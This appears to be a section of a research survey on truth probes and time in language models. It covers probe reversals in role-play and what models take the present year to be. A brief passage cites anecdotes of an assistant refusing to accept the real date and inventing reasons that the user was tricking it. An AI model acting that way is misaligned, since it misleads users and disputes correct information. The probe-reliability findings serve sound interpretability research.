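Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of contexts longer than Bob's name in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open chat assistant. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations as it read each possible answer to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the factual one, then added up the differences over all the questions in a set. A negative total means that the probe tends to classify the wrong answers as factual.

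They began with a prompt telling the assistant that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After this prompt and a few examples, the total became negative, even for questions that hadn't come up in the conversation. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. The original probe had evidently detected something closer to the answer the assistant was supposed to give than to the truth.

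The researchers therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day questions included, so that the same direction had to work with or without that instruction. They gave the model two scripts that it hadn't written and probed it at successive points. In one, an AI system discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. Scores for ordinary science questions changed little, but for questions related to the conversation, the ranking of factual and non-factual answers reversed. This also happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness.

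The frequency of claims in the training text can't easily explain this, because the weights didn't change during the conversation. The result is consistent with the probe detecting what the current speaker would say or what the context supports. Two other results favor the speaker explanation. The scores swung back and forth when the script was an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect than a conversation in which the assistant took part.

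Some of the reversals may be less alarming than they look. The correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who "you" refers to. If the conversation has established a character who has qualia (conscious sensations), "yes" could be true of that character, just as it is true in the Holmes stories that Holmes lives in Baker Street. The direction might then represent truth in the narrated world. This explanation fits claims about chakras less well, since the character's identity shouldn't change whether they are true.

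Lampinen and colleagues' result is also compatible with the Alice and Bob result. Their probe learned only from generic questions, which remained fairly stable. A probe that also learned from topics on which a conversation had reversed the answers might find a more stable representation of the facts, as retraining did for opposite day. But researchers can't include every possible conversation in the training data, so a probe that passes existing tests could still fail during a new role-play.

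### Popular opinion

None of these experiments excludes the possibility that a probe detects what most text says, because their questions mostly had uncontroversial answers.

Farquhar and colleagues came closest to separating them when they applied unsupervised probes to the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. With a plain prompt, the probes' accuracy on Chinchilla was poor. Accuracy improved when the prompt introduced the careful Professor Smith, and also when the prompt dropped the professor and kept only the instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. The differences were less systematic in other models. If these probes detected a fixed record of the truth, such instructions shouldn't have changed their accuracy.

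Misconceptions are difficult to use as a test because a probe might classify a myth as true either by detecting its popularity or by correctly detecting that the model has stored it as fact. Slocum and colleagues' finetuned models illustrate the second case. A probe that classifies the false cake-baking temperature implanted in them as true could be correctly detecting what the model has stored as fact.

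A cleaner experiment would use invented facts. Most of the training documents would repeat a false version, while a smaller group, from sources that are accurate on other questions, would give the true one. Researchers would first check that the model used the minority version, both in its answers and in calculations that depend on it. They would then apply a probe trained on unrelated facts. If the probe labelled the majority version as true, it would be detecting how often a version appears in the training data rather than which version the model uses.

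That experiment needs a measure of what the model believes that doesn't come from a probe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) proposes to infer a single latent variable from a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. Highly capable models fit this description well. But outputs come from whichever speaker the prompt selects, so the variable may describe the Assistant's beliefs rather than everything the network has stored. Applying the method to Mallen and colleagues' models would help settle this. If the inferred belief changed when "Bob" replaced "Alice" in the prompt while a middle-layer probe's result stayed the same, the two methods would be measuring different things.

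## Facts that expire and text without dates

Researchers usually test truth probes on statements whose truth doesn't change, such as that Paris is in France. But some statements, such as the one placing Australia's parliament in Melbourne, go out of date. To handle such cases, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, write a fact as

(subject, relation, object, start date, end date).

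A time-indexed fact includes the period in which it holds. For example, (Australia, seat of the federal parliament, Melbourne, 1901, 1927) records that the parliament sat in Melbourne from 1901 to 1927. A date is correct for a fact if it lies wholly inside the period, and incorrect if it lies wholly outside. The year 1927 is transitional because parliament sat in both Melbourne and Canberra that year.

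When two writers disagree about an unchanging fact, at least one is wrong. But a newspaper from 1920 and another from 1930 can contradict each other about the parliament and both be right, so their contradiction is no evidence that either is unreliable. A method that infers reliability from agreement would count such changes as errors. Suppose three writers answer the same yes-or-no questions correctly, two of them in 2025 and one in 1925, and 30% of the answers changed in between. The modern writers agree with each other on every question and with the old one on 70%. The agreement formula then gives the modern writers an accuracy of 100% and the old one 70%. With two old writers and one modern writer, the modern one would get 70%.

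### Answers from different years compete

Suppose Adams was a town's mayor from 2015 through 2022, and Baker took over at the start of 2023. A model's training text runs to the end of 2024. It includes 100 sentences naming the current mayor from each year Adams served and 150 from each year Baker served. All were accurate when written, but none has a date.

That makes 800 sentences for Adams and 300 for Baker, so the best prediction after "The mayor is" gives Adams a probability of 0.73 and Baker 0.27. A program that always picks the most probable name would still answer "Adams" two years after he left office. At these rates, Baker wouldn't overtake him until her sixth year as mayor. The average loss on the name is 0.59, and it would fall to 0 if every sentence stated its year.

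Real models often give answers that used to be right. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored each model answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. The largest LLaMA-2 model, whose training text ran to September 2022, scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 against the best match from any year. The second test is easier because it accepts many answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the model's wrong answers were out of date rather than invented.

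The model also seems to have known many of the newer answers. Adding "as of year 2022" and five example questions to the prompt raised its score for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. Finetuning it on 5,000 other questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year, raised the score to 27.9. The improvement was no larger on test questions that resembled the finetuning questions, so the model probably hadn't just memorised new facts. The five examples may account for much of the gain from prompting. In later work cited by *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's administrative reform, stating the date and the training cutoff usually helped only a little.

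### Putting the date in front of the text

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear account of this problem, which it called averaging. A model trained on some texts that describe LeBron James as a Cavaliers player and others that describe him as a Lakers player may have little confidence in either answer. The paper's remedy was to put a date such as "year: 2014" in front of each text, so that the model could link each team to different years.

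To test this, they used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to write 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries about matters such as employers, sports teams and heads of government. Each query is tied to one year from 2010 to 2020. They then continued training T5, a model that fills gaps in text instead of predicting the next token, on news from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained on the news without dates, and another on the same news with the year in front. A third version was nine separate models, one for each year. The table gives scores for word overlap with the correct answer.

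| Training | Wikidata facts, 2010–18 | Wikidata facts, 2019–20 | Gaps in news, 2010–18 | Gaps in news, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Year in front | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

Dates helped only slightly, and the benefit depended on model size. Over all the years, the smallest model scored slightly worse on the Wikidata facts with dates than without them, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, gained 2.1 points. The pattern of errors is better evidence of averaging than the overall scores are. The undated model did well on facts that held for a long time but worse on those that held for less than five years. It predicted Janet Yellen as chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, though Jerome Powell had replaced her the year before. It also predicted Theresa May as head of the British government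 in 2011, five years before she took office, so the competing answer can also come from a later year.

None of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it more often carried over facts that had stayed the same.

A model should be less sure about next year's facts than about this year's, especially where facts change often. Dhingra and colleagues tested this with 86 handwritten queries about the future, such as where the Space Needle will be in 2022 and where that year's NBA All-Star Game will take place. A T5 model without the news training was about equally confident whatever the year or type of fact. The models trained on several years of news, with or without dates, became less certain about later years, most of all about things that change frequently. The dated model's confidence also stayed steady on facts that rarely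 or never change, at least until 2022. So the news training reduced overconfidence even without dates, and adding dates helped further. With so few queries, this result is only suggestive.

A date in front of the text helps a model only if using the date lowers the training loss. Zhao and Zhu (2026) showed this in *Specialists Learn Faster* with invented biographies of 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. In one version of the data, every record began with its year. A model trained on these records in shuffled order learned to answer questions about any year. When each person's records came in chronological order, the model answered well about the years it had just seen but forgot the earlier ones, even though the records were still dated.

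They explain the difference by how much the year lowers the best possible loss. This equals the mutual information

*I*(value; year | person and attribute),

which measures how much the year reveals about, say, an employer once the person is known. In the example of the mayor, it is 0.59 over the whole corpus. But in a stretch of training that covers only 2015 to 2022, every sentence names Adams, so the year adds nothing. Chronological training consists of such stretches, and Zhao and Zhu found that the year was worth close to nothing in them. The model could therefore ignore it.

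Models trained chronologically needed 27 to 58% fewer steps to learn a corrected or new fact, so a developer may have to accept weaker memory of the past to make a model easier to update.

Other projects separate training text by date to avoid competition between years. *TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate network from scratch on each period and combines their predictions. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains models with yearly cutoffs so that later events can't influence their answers about earlier ones. Both approaches require each document's publication date, and *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) advises developers to preserve those dates. That paper also found that recent text was often the better choice for pretraining.

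### How well models match facts with dates

Most developers don't put dates in front of their training text, but many sentences mention a year, so ordinary models can still learn when some facts held. Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 of them on 2,003 well-known facts about the past. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the same answer after two versions of a question that differed only in the date. For example, "Barack Obama" should be more probable after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998.

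The five best models ranked the correct date higher in 72 to 83% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But even the most consistent model, a version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts.

The 6% makes the models look worse than they are. An average fact had 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, divided among years, months and exact days. Since the researchers compared only dates of the same precision, that comes to about 270 comparisons. If a model got each comparison right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all of them right for only about 7% of such facts.

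Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts on which a model won at least 95% of its comparisons, and measured how far off the dates were in the comparisons it lost. In 9% of these failures, the distance between the wrong date and the midpoint of the fact's period was at least three times the length of the period. For an eight-year presidency, that is 24 years or more. Someone who knew roughly when Obama was president would be unlikely to make that mistake.

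Models also failed to transfer knowledge between years, months and days. If Obama was president throughout 2011, he was president in May 2011 and on 15 May 2011. Yet when one of the five most consistent models answered every question about a fact correctly at one level of precision, it made at least one mistake at another level 38% of the time. Explaining in the prompt that years contain months and months contain days only reduced this to 32%. These models seem to have learned to associate facts with particular forms of date and a rough period, rather than learning when each fact starts and stops being true and working out the rest from that.

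### How a year changes the answer inside a model

A model can still answer a dated question correctly, so something in the network must use the year to choose among the stored alternatives. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that mattered only for facts that change. They found one or two in each of three small chat models and called them temporal heads. The table shows the effect of setting the output of these heads to zero.

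| Model | Heads removed | Changing facts, before and after (%) | Unchanging facts, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 29.7, 25.6 | 61.8, 61.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1 | 22.4, 19.8 | 62.7, 62.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4, 26.0 | 59.8, 60.6 |

The damage was specific to facts that change over time, and the models often switched to an answer from another year, such as an earlier president. The same heads also responded, though more weakly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't depend on a number in the prompt. In one case, Park and colleagues copied a head's activation from prompts that the model answered correctly and added it to a prompt that it answered incorrectly. The model's answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer for that year.

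Without these heads, however, the models kept most of their ability to answer dated questions. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found a more distributed process in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Blocking attention from different words to the year showed that the year influences the answer by two routes.

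On one route, information about the year reaches the tokens of Ronaldo's name in the early and middle layers. To test this, the researchers copied the activations at the end of the name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while the player's other clubs were largely unaffected. A general "2010" adjustment, estimated from other people's names, produced at most about a quarter of this effect. So the network's representation of the name already favours the club for that year, in addition to carrying the year itself.

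Later attention heads then read the name differently depending on the question. Niwa and colleagues chose the 10% of heads whose attention to the name changed most with the question, and removed what those heads took from it. The correct answer stopped being the model's top prediction in 52 to 67% of prompts. Removing a similar contribution from random heads had this effect in only 8 to 12%.

On the other route, information about the year passes directly to the last word of the prompt. Transferring only this signal from one prompt to the other recovered 37 to 49% of the difference in preference between the two clubs. Almost all of this effect depended on the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. When the researchers held the output of these layers fixed, the recovery was at most 1%.

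The effects of the two routes were roughly additive and together accounted for 69 to 90% of the year's influence. The route through the name produced 64 to 75% of the combined effect for questions about political offices, but only 20 to 46% for questions about sports teams.

Niwa and colleagues used only questions that the models answered correctly, with the year at the start of an English sentence. Their results explain how dated recall succeeds, but not why a model that knows a fact by year can get it wrong when asked by month. An undated question contains no year for either route to use, so the model has to supply one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) investigates this case.

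### The date described, the date written and the place in training

A history of Australia written in 2024 may say that parliament met in Melbourne in 1920. That sentence describes 1920, was written in 2024, and might appear at any point in a model's training. A date in front of the text usually gives only the date of writing.

Dhingra and colleagues report that only 3.9% of the sentences in their news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and just over half of those mentioned the year of publication. For the other 96%, they had to use the publication date as the date described, which works for much daily news but not for history or plans. Some researchers have therefore trained models on both publication dates and the dates mentioned in the text. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes one such model, whose training tasks included working out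 when a document was published and filling in dates missing from its text.

Web archives often also record the day a page was saved, which models can mistake for the date of its facts. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models by giving them two versions of a Wikipedia page, each labelled with a collection date, and asking a dated question. Replacing the labels with two neighbouring days, while leaving the text unchanged, cut the share of answers that matched the later version by 38 to 51 percentage points. Telling the models to ignore the collection date didn't remove the effect. The experiment concerns prompts, but it suggests a risk for training as well. If developers prefixed training documents with their collection dates, a 1920 newspaper saved in 2024 would teach a model that Australia's parliament sat in Melbourne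 in 2024.

A model's activations can also reflect when in training it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) reused the idea of giving famous people meaningless aliases. They finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about six groups of aliases, one group after another. When they averaged the model's activations for each group, the six averages lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases the probe had not been trained on.

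The line seems to track how recently the model was trained on a group. Training on an early group again moved that group to the recent end, but so did training on a group for longer, so the line doesn't separate recency from the amount of training. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of its activations didn't fully explain the result. Even after 30 more passes through all the groups shuffled together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

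After some extra finetuning, a model trained on two groups could also report with 80% accuracy which group a new alias came from. This shows that models can use the information, but not that they do so when answering ordinary questions. The experiments used only finetuning, on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

Even if large models keep such a record of their pretraining, it would be little help in working out when facts held, because developers normally shuffle documents from different years. It could become useful when developers later update a model with newer text, since what the model learned last would then usually be current. Researchers could test whether a model relies on training order by training it on dated records of an invented succession of mayors, newest first, and then asking who the mayor is. If it named the earliest mayor, the training order would have outweighed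 the dates in the records.

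## Which year a model takes to be the present

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, uses two methods to measure which year a model takes to be the present. One uses verb tense and the other asks the model directly. The two years these methods give come from different stages of training.

### Where "was" turns into "is"

For the first measure, the researchers prompted base models with "In 1950 there", "In 1951 there" and so on up to 2050. For each year, they compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future verbs are more probable than the past ones.

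Across 13 base models, the year a model took to be the present differed from the end of its pretraining text by 0.85 years on average. It was too early for eight models, right for four and too late for one. An estimate that also included the month was slightly closer on average, although it placed OLMo2-7B's present in January 2029, five years too late.

The associative year seems to come directly from the training text. OLMo2 was pretrained in two stages, first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller selected collection. In samples of that text, the verb after "In [year] there" switches from past tense to present or future at 2020 in the first stage and at 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller OLMo2 model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

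An example with invented numbers shows why tense should follow the end of the text so closely. Suppose that writers mention any given year 100 times in the present or future tense, before or during that year, and 60 times in the past tense in each later year. If the text stops in December 2023, past-tense mentions outnumber the others for 2021 (120 to 100) but not for 2022 (60 to 100), so the associative year is 2022. Adding more old documents about earlier decades wouldn't change the result.

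Facts are different, because mentions of an answer accumulate for as long as it is true. In the earlier example of the two mayors, mentions from Adams's eight years in office still outnumbered those from Baker's two. A model trained on that text could begin a sentence with "In 2023" and then name as mayor someone who left office in 2022.

OLMo2 shows this kind of split. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the two base models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of the prompts, and an outdated but once-correct answer for 81%.

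### Old text in new crawls

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that a model's training text can be older than its official cutoff suggests. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, they found the month whose versions it predicted best, which they call the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

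Models trained on the Pile, an open collection, had an effective cutoff of March 2020. That is the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, which its developers included three times. The RedPajama models' training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that text were older versions, most of them from Common Crawl.

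A crawl from 2023 can contain Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016, because other sites copy articles and never update them. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Removing duplicates can also make a model more out of date. Models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeated copies of Wikipedia had an earlier effective cutoff, because the March 2020 articles no longer outnumbered the old ones.

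Van Adrichem and colleagues treated the effective cutoff as an estimate of when the training text ends, and found it wrong by 2.71 years on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose training text runs to December 2023, the effective cutoff was May 2019 and the associative year was 2022. The comparison is a little unfair to the effective cutoff, an older method that finds the version of a source that dominates the training text rather than the latest one. The effective cutoff is more useful to someone asking a model about tax rules, because the answer depends on which year's rules the model mostly trained on.

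Zhao and colleagues found a similar lag in Llama-2. Its out-of-date answers best matched the correct answers for 2019, although its training text extended into 2022.

### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the average year a model gives in response to ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for a base model or "As of today, what is the year?" for an assistant. Base models don't answer consistently. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and it assigned a probability of only about 6% to its chosen year.

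That changed with supervised finetuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations. The model then answered 2023 with a probability of about 60%, however the question was worded.

To find out what had caused the change, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the finetuning on altered conversations. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they added 200 to every number from 1,000 to 9,799, the model answered 2223. So learning to follow instructions makes the answer consistent, and the years in the example conversations largely determine which year the model gives.

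### Changing one year without the other

If a single stored year controlled both the model's use of tense and the year it states, changing that stored year would change both. The researchers tried several ways of moving the smaller OLMo2 model to a new year: stating the year in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), finetuning the model on conversations with shifted years, and editing its weights directly. Each cell gives the stated year first and the tense-based year second.

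| Target year | Year given in the prompt | Finetuned on shifted years | Weights edited for the stated year | Weights edited for tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

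Over 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the prompt made the stated year match the target exactly in 94.6% of cases and the tense-based year match in 1.7%. The last two columns are the best evidence against a single internal representation of the present year, because each edit changed the year it targeted and left the other near 2020.

The network also seems to compute the year implied by its verb tense differently from the year it states when asked. In OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the activations at the last token of the prompt's year controlled the tense. Copying the activations along that direction from a prompt with a different year changed the verb to suit that year. The parts of the network that affected the stated year varied with the wording of the question.

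This direction represents something about the year in the prompt, such as whether 1960 is past, rather than which year is the present. The network may simply associate each year with a tense, much as it associates each country with a capital. If so, the associative "current year" is the point where the associated tense changes, and the network stores no present year that a prompt could replace.

The 94.6% and 1.7% come from one small model trained on conversations with the year in the system prompt. Without that training, the same prompt produced the right stated year in 50.7% of cases. Results for other models vary widely. Qwen3.5-27B's stated year matched every target, and its tense matched 53.3% of them. Gemma-3-4B did better on tense (39.9%) than on the stated year (23.1%), so the stated year isn't always easier to change.

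Some of the unchanged verbs may also not be mistakes. The model has to continue a fragment of text, and the writer of that fragment may not live in the year the system prompt gives. Someone who is told that it is 1988 and handed a page beginning "In 2005 there" might reasonably conclude that the page was written later. But this can't explain the results of the weight edits, which used no such prompt.

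### Assistants that disputed the date

Models sometimes reject the real date. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two posts on X from 2025. In November, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. In September, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Nano Banana, Google's image model, had described December 2024 as in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

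Willison's is the stranger case, because the model's training text should have covered the month in question. The year the model stated may have come from older example conversations, which the finetuning experiments suggest can happen.

The mixture rule may explain Karpathy's case. A document written before 2025 that gives the present date as November 2025 is nearly always fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A model trained mainly on text from before 2025 may therefore treat a correct date as a sign that the conversation is a story or a test. Post-training that teaches assistants to resist users' false claims could make this worse. Both posts are anecdotes, though, and no controlled test supports either explanation.

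Developers can reduce the problem by putting the date in the system prompt, as Meta does for Llama 3. The rise from 50.7% to 94.6% suggests that this works better if the model has trained on conversations that begin the same way.

### Inferring the period from other cues

A model can also infer a period from text that mentions no year. Zhao and colleagues finetuned Llama-2 on undated questions with answers from a chosen year, and could move its answers to other questions towards years besides 2022. The table gives the model's scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answers.

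| Finetuning answers | Score for 2021 | Score for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Correct in 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Correct in 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Each model finetuned on answers from a single year did best on that year. Finetuning on answers from 2010 raised the score for 2010 to as much as 2.8 times its original value, while finetuning on answers from randomly chosen years didn't move the model towards a recent date. Under the mixture rule, every answer is evidence about the period the text comes from, and only answers from one period all support the same conclusion.

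Developers can cause such a shift by accident. Finetuning on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, moved the model towards 2017, probably because much of the dataset's information dates from around then. The model was easiest to move to 2019 and harder to move to the most recent years, perhaps because the web did not yet contain much text about them.

This experiment used the same kind of question for training and testing, so the model could have learned a narrow rule such as "prefer the newer name in a list". The bird-name experiment that Marks and colleagues cite is harder to explain that way, because archaic bird names and a count of 38 American states have little in common except the period they come from.

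Even so, the model may have adopted a nineteenth-century character without changing which year it takes to be the present. Measuring its associative year would help to show whether this happened. If the model still continues "In 1950 there" with "was", the training probably changed the character but not the link between years and tenses.

### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers fix the period a model takes to be the present by leaving later text out of its training data. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to a summary on daily.dev. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, the largest such model at the time. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Willison (2026), in *Introducing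 talkie*, notes that this is also the cutoff for the public domain in the United States.

Ranke's developers say that the 1913 version names Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions when asked about the gravest dangers to peace. No prompt could make it describe the First World War from memory, because its training text contains no account of it.

But these models don't describe the world of a single year. As Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out, 1930 is only the latest date of talkie's text. Talkie should therefore have the problem of competing answers too. Its training period includes 26 years in which Australia's parliament sat in Melbourne and less than four in which it sat in Canberra, so it might well answer "Melbourne" if asked where the parliament sits, with no date given. The associative year should be much closer to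 the cutoff. Ranke's five versions would be a good test, since they differ mainly in when their text ends.

These models also describe only the world that people published and archives preserved, and later material can get into their training text. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026), which introduces a model trained on English from before 1913, lists this leakage among the main difficulties, along with designing post-training that suits the period. Talkie's developers took its example instructions and responses from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, they then trained it further using another language model to judge its answers. That judge was probably a modern model, whose preferences would come from long after 1930.

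A cutoff also doesn't limit a model to what people knew at the time. *Introducing talkie* reports that models trained on pre-1931 text can sometimes write correct programs in Python, a 1990s language, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The correct programs are either one line long or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

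### Asking a model to forget

Training a new model for every cutoff is expensive, so researchers have tried prompting an existing model to ignore everything after a certain date. This would be useful for testing forecasts, because a model that has trained on the outcome can seem to predict it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such prompts on facts that changed, words that gained new meanings, and events whose course changed because of something that happened after the cutoff.

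For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as planned, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Across three models and two prompts, the average success rate was 82.5% for facts and 70.0% for word meanings, but only 19.2% for indirectly affected events like the Olympics. The table gives results for one of the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

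| Model | Facts (%) | Word meanings (%) | Indirectly affected events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6 | 57.8 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 74.6 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.1 | 66.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 89.9 | 56.8 | 47.8 |

The reasoning models did much better on the last kind of question, probably because they could work out which later events to disregard. The figures for word meanings are the least informative, since any shift towards the older meaning, however small, counted as a success.

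The low scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt on GPT-4o, and the model changed its answer on 56.7% of the indirectly affected events, not 14.4%. They kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. Under a stricter test, which required the correct pre-cutoff answer, GPT-4o scored 50.5%. This rose to 66.4% when the model first had to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates. Telling it to think step by step lowered the score to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events.

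Asai and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event. They used only events the model could date correctly. It answered "no" 72.0% of the time with the basic prompt and 89.5% with the additional recall steps. But "no" was the right answer to every question with a cutoff, so the model would also have scored well if a prompt had just made it more likely to say "no". Adding cutoffs a few years after each event, where the answer should be "yes", would show whether this happened.

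Even when an answer changes, the later knowledge is still in the weights and can affect answers in ways that are hard to notice. Researchers could check for this using models with real yearly cutoffs, such as the DatedGPT series. They could ask one of these models and a prompted modern model the same questions about what would happen next, and see whether the modern model's forecasts were suspiciously accurate.
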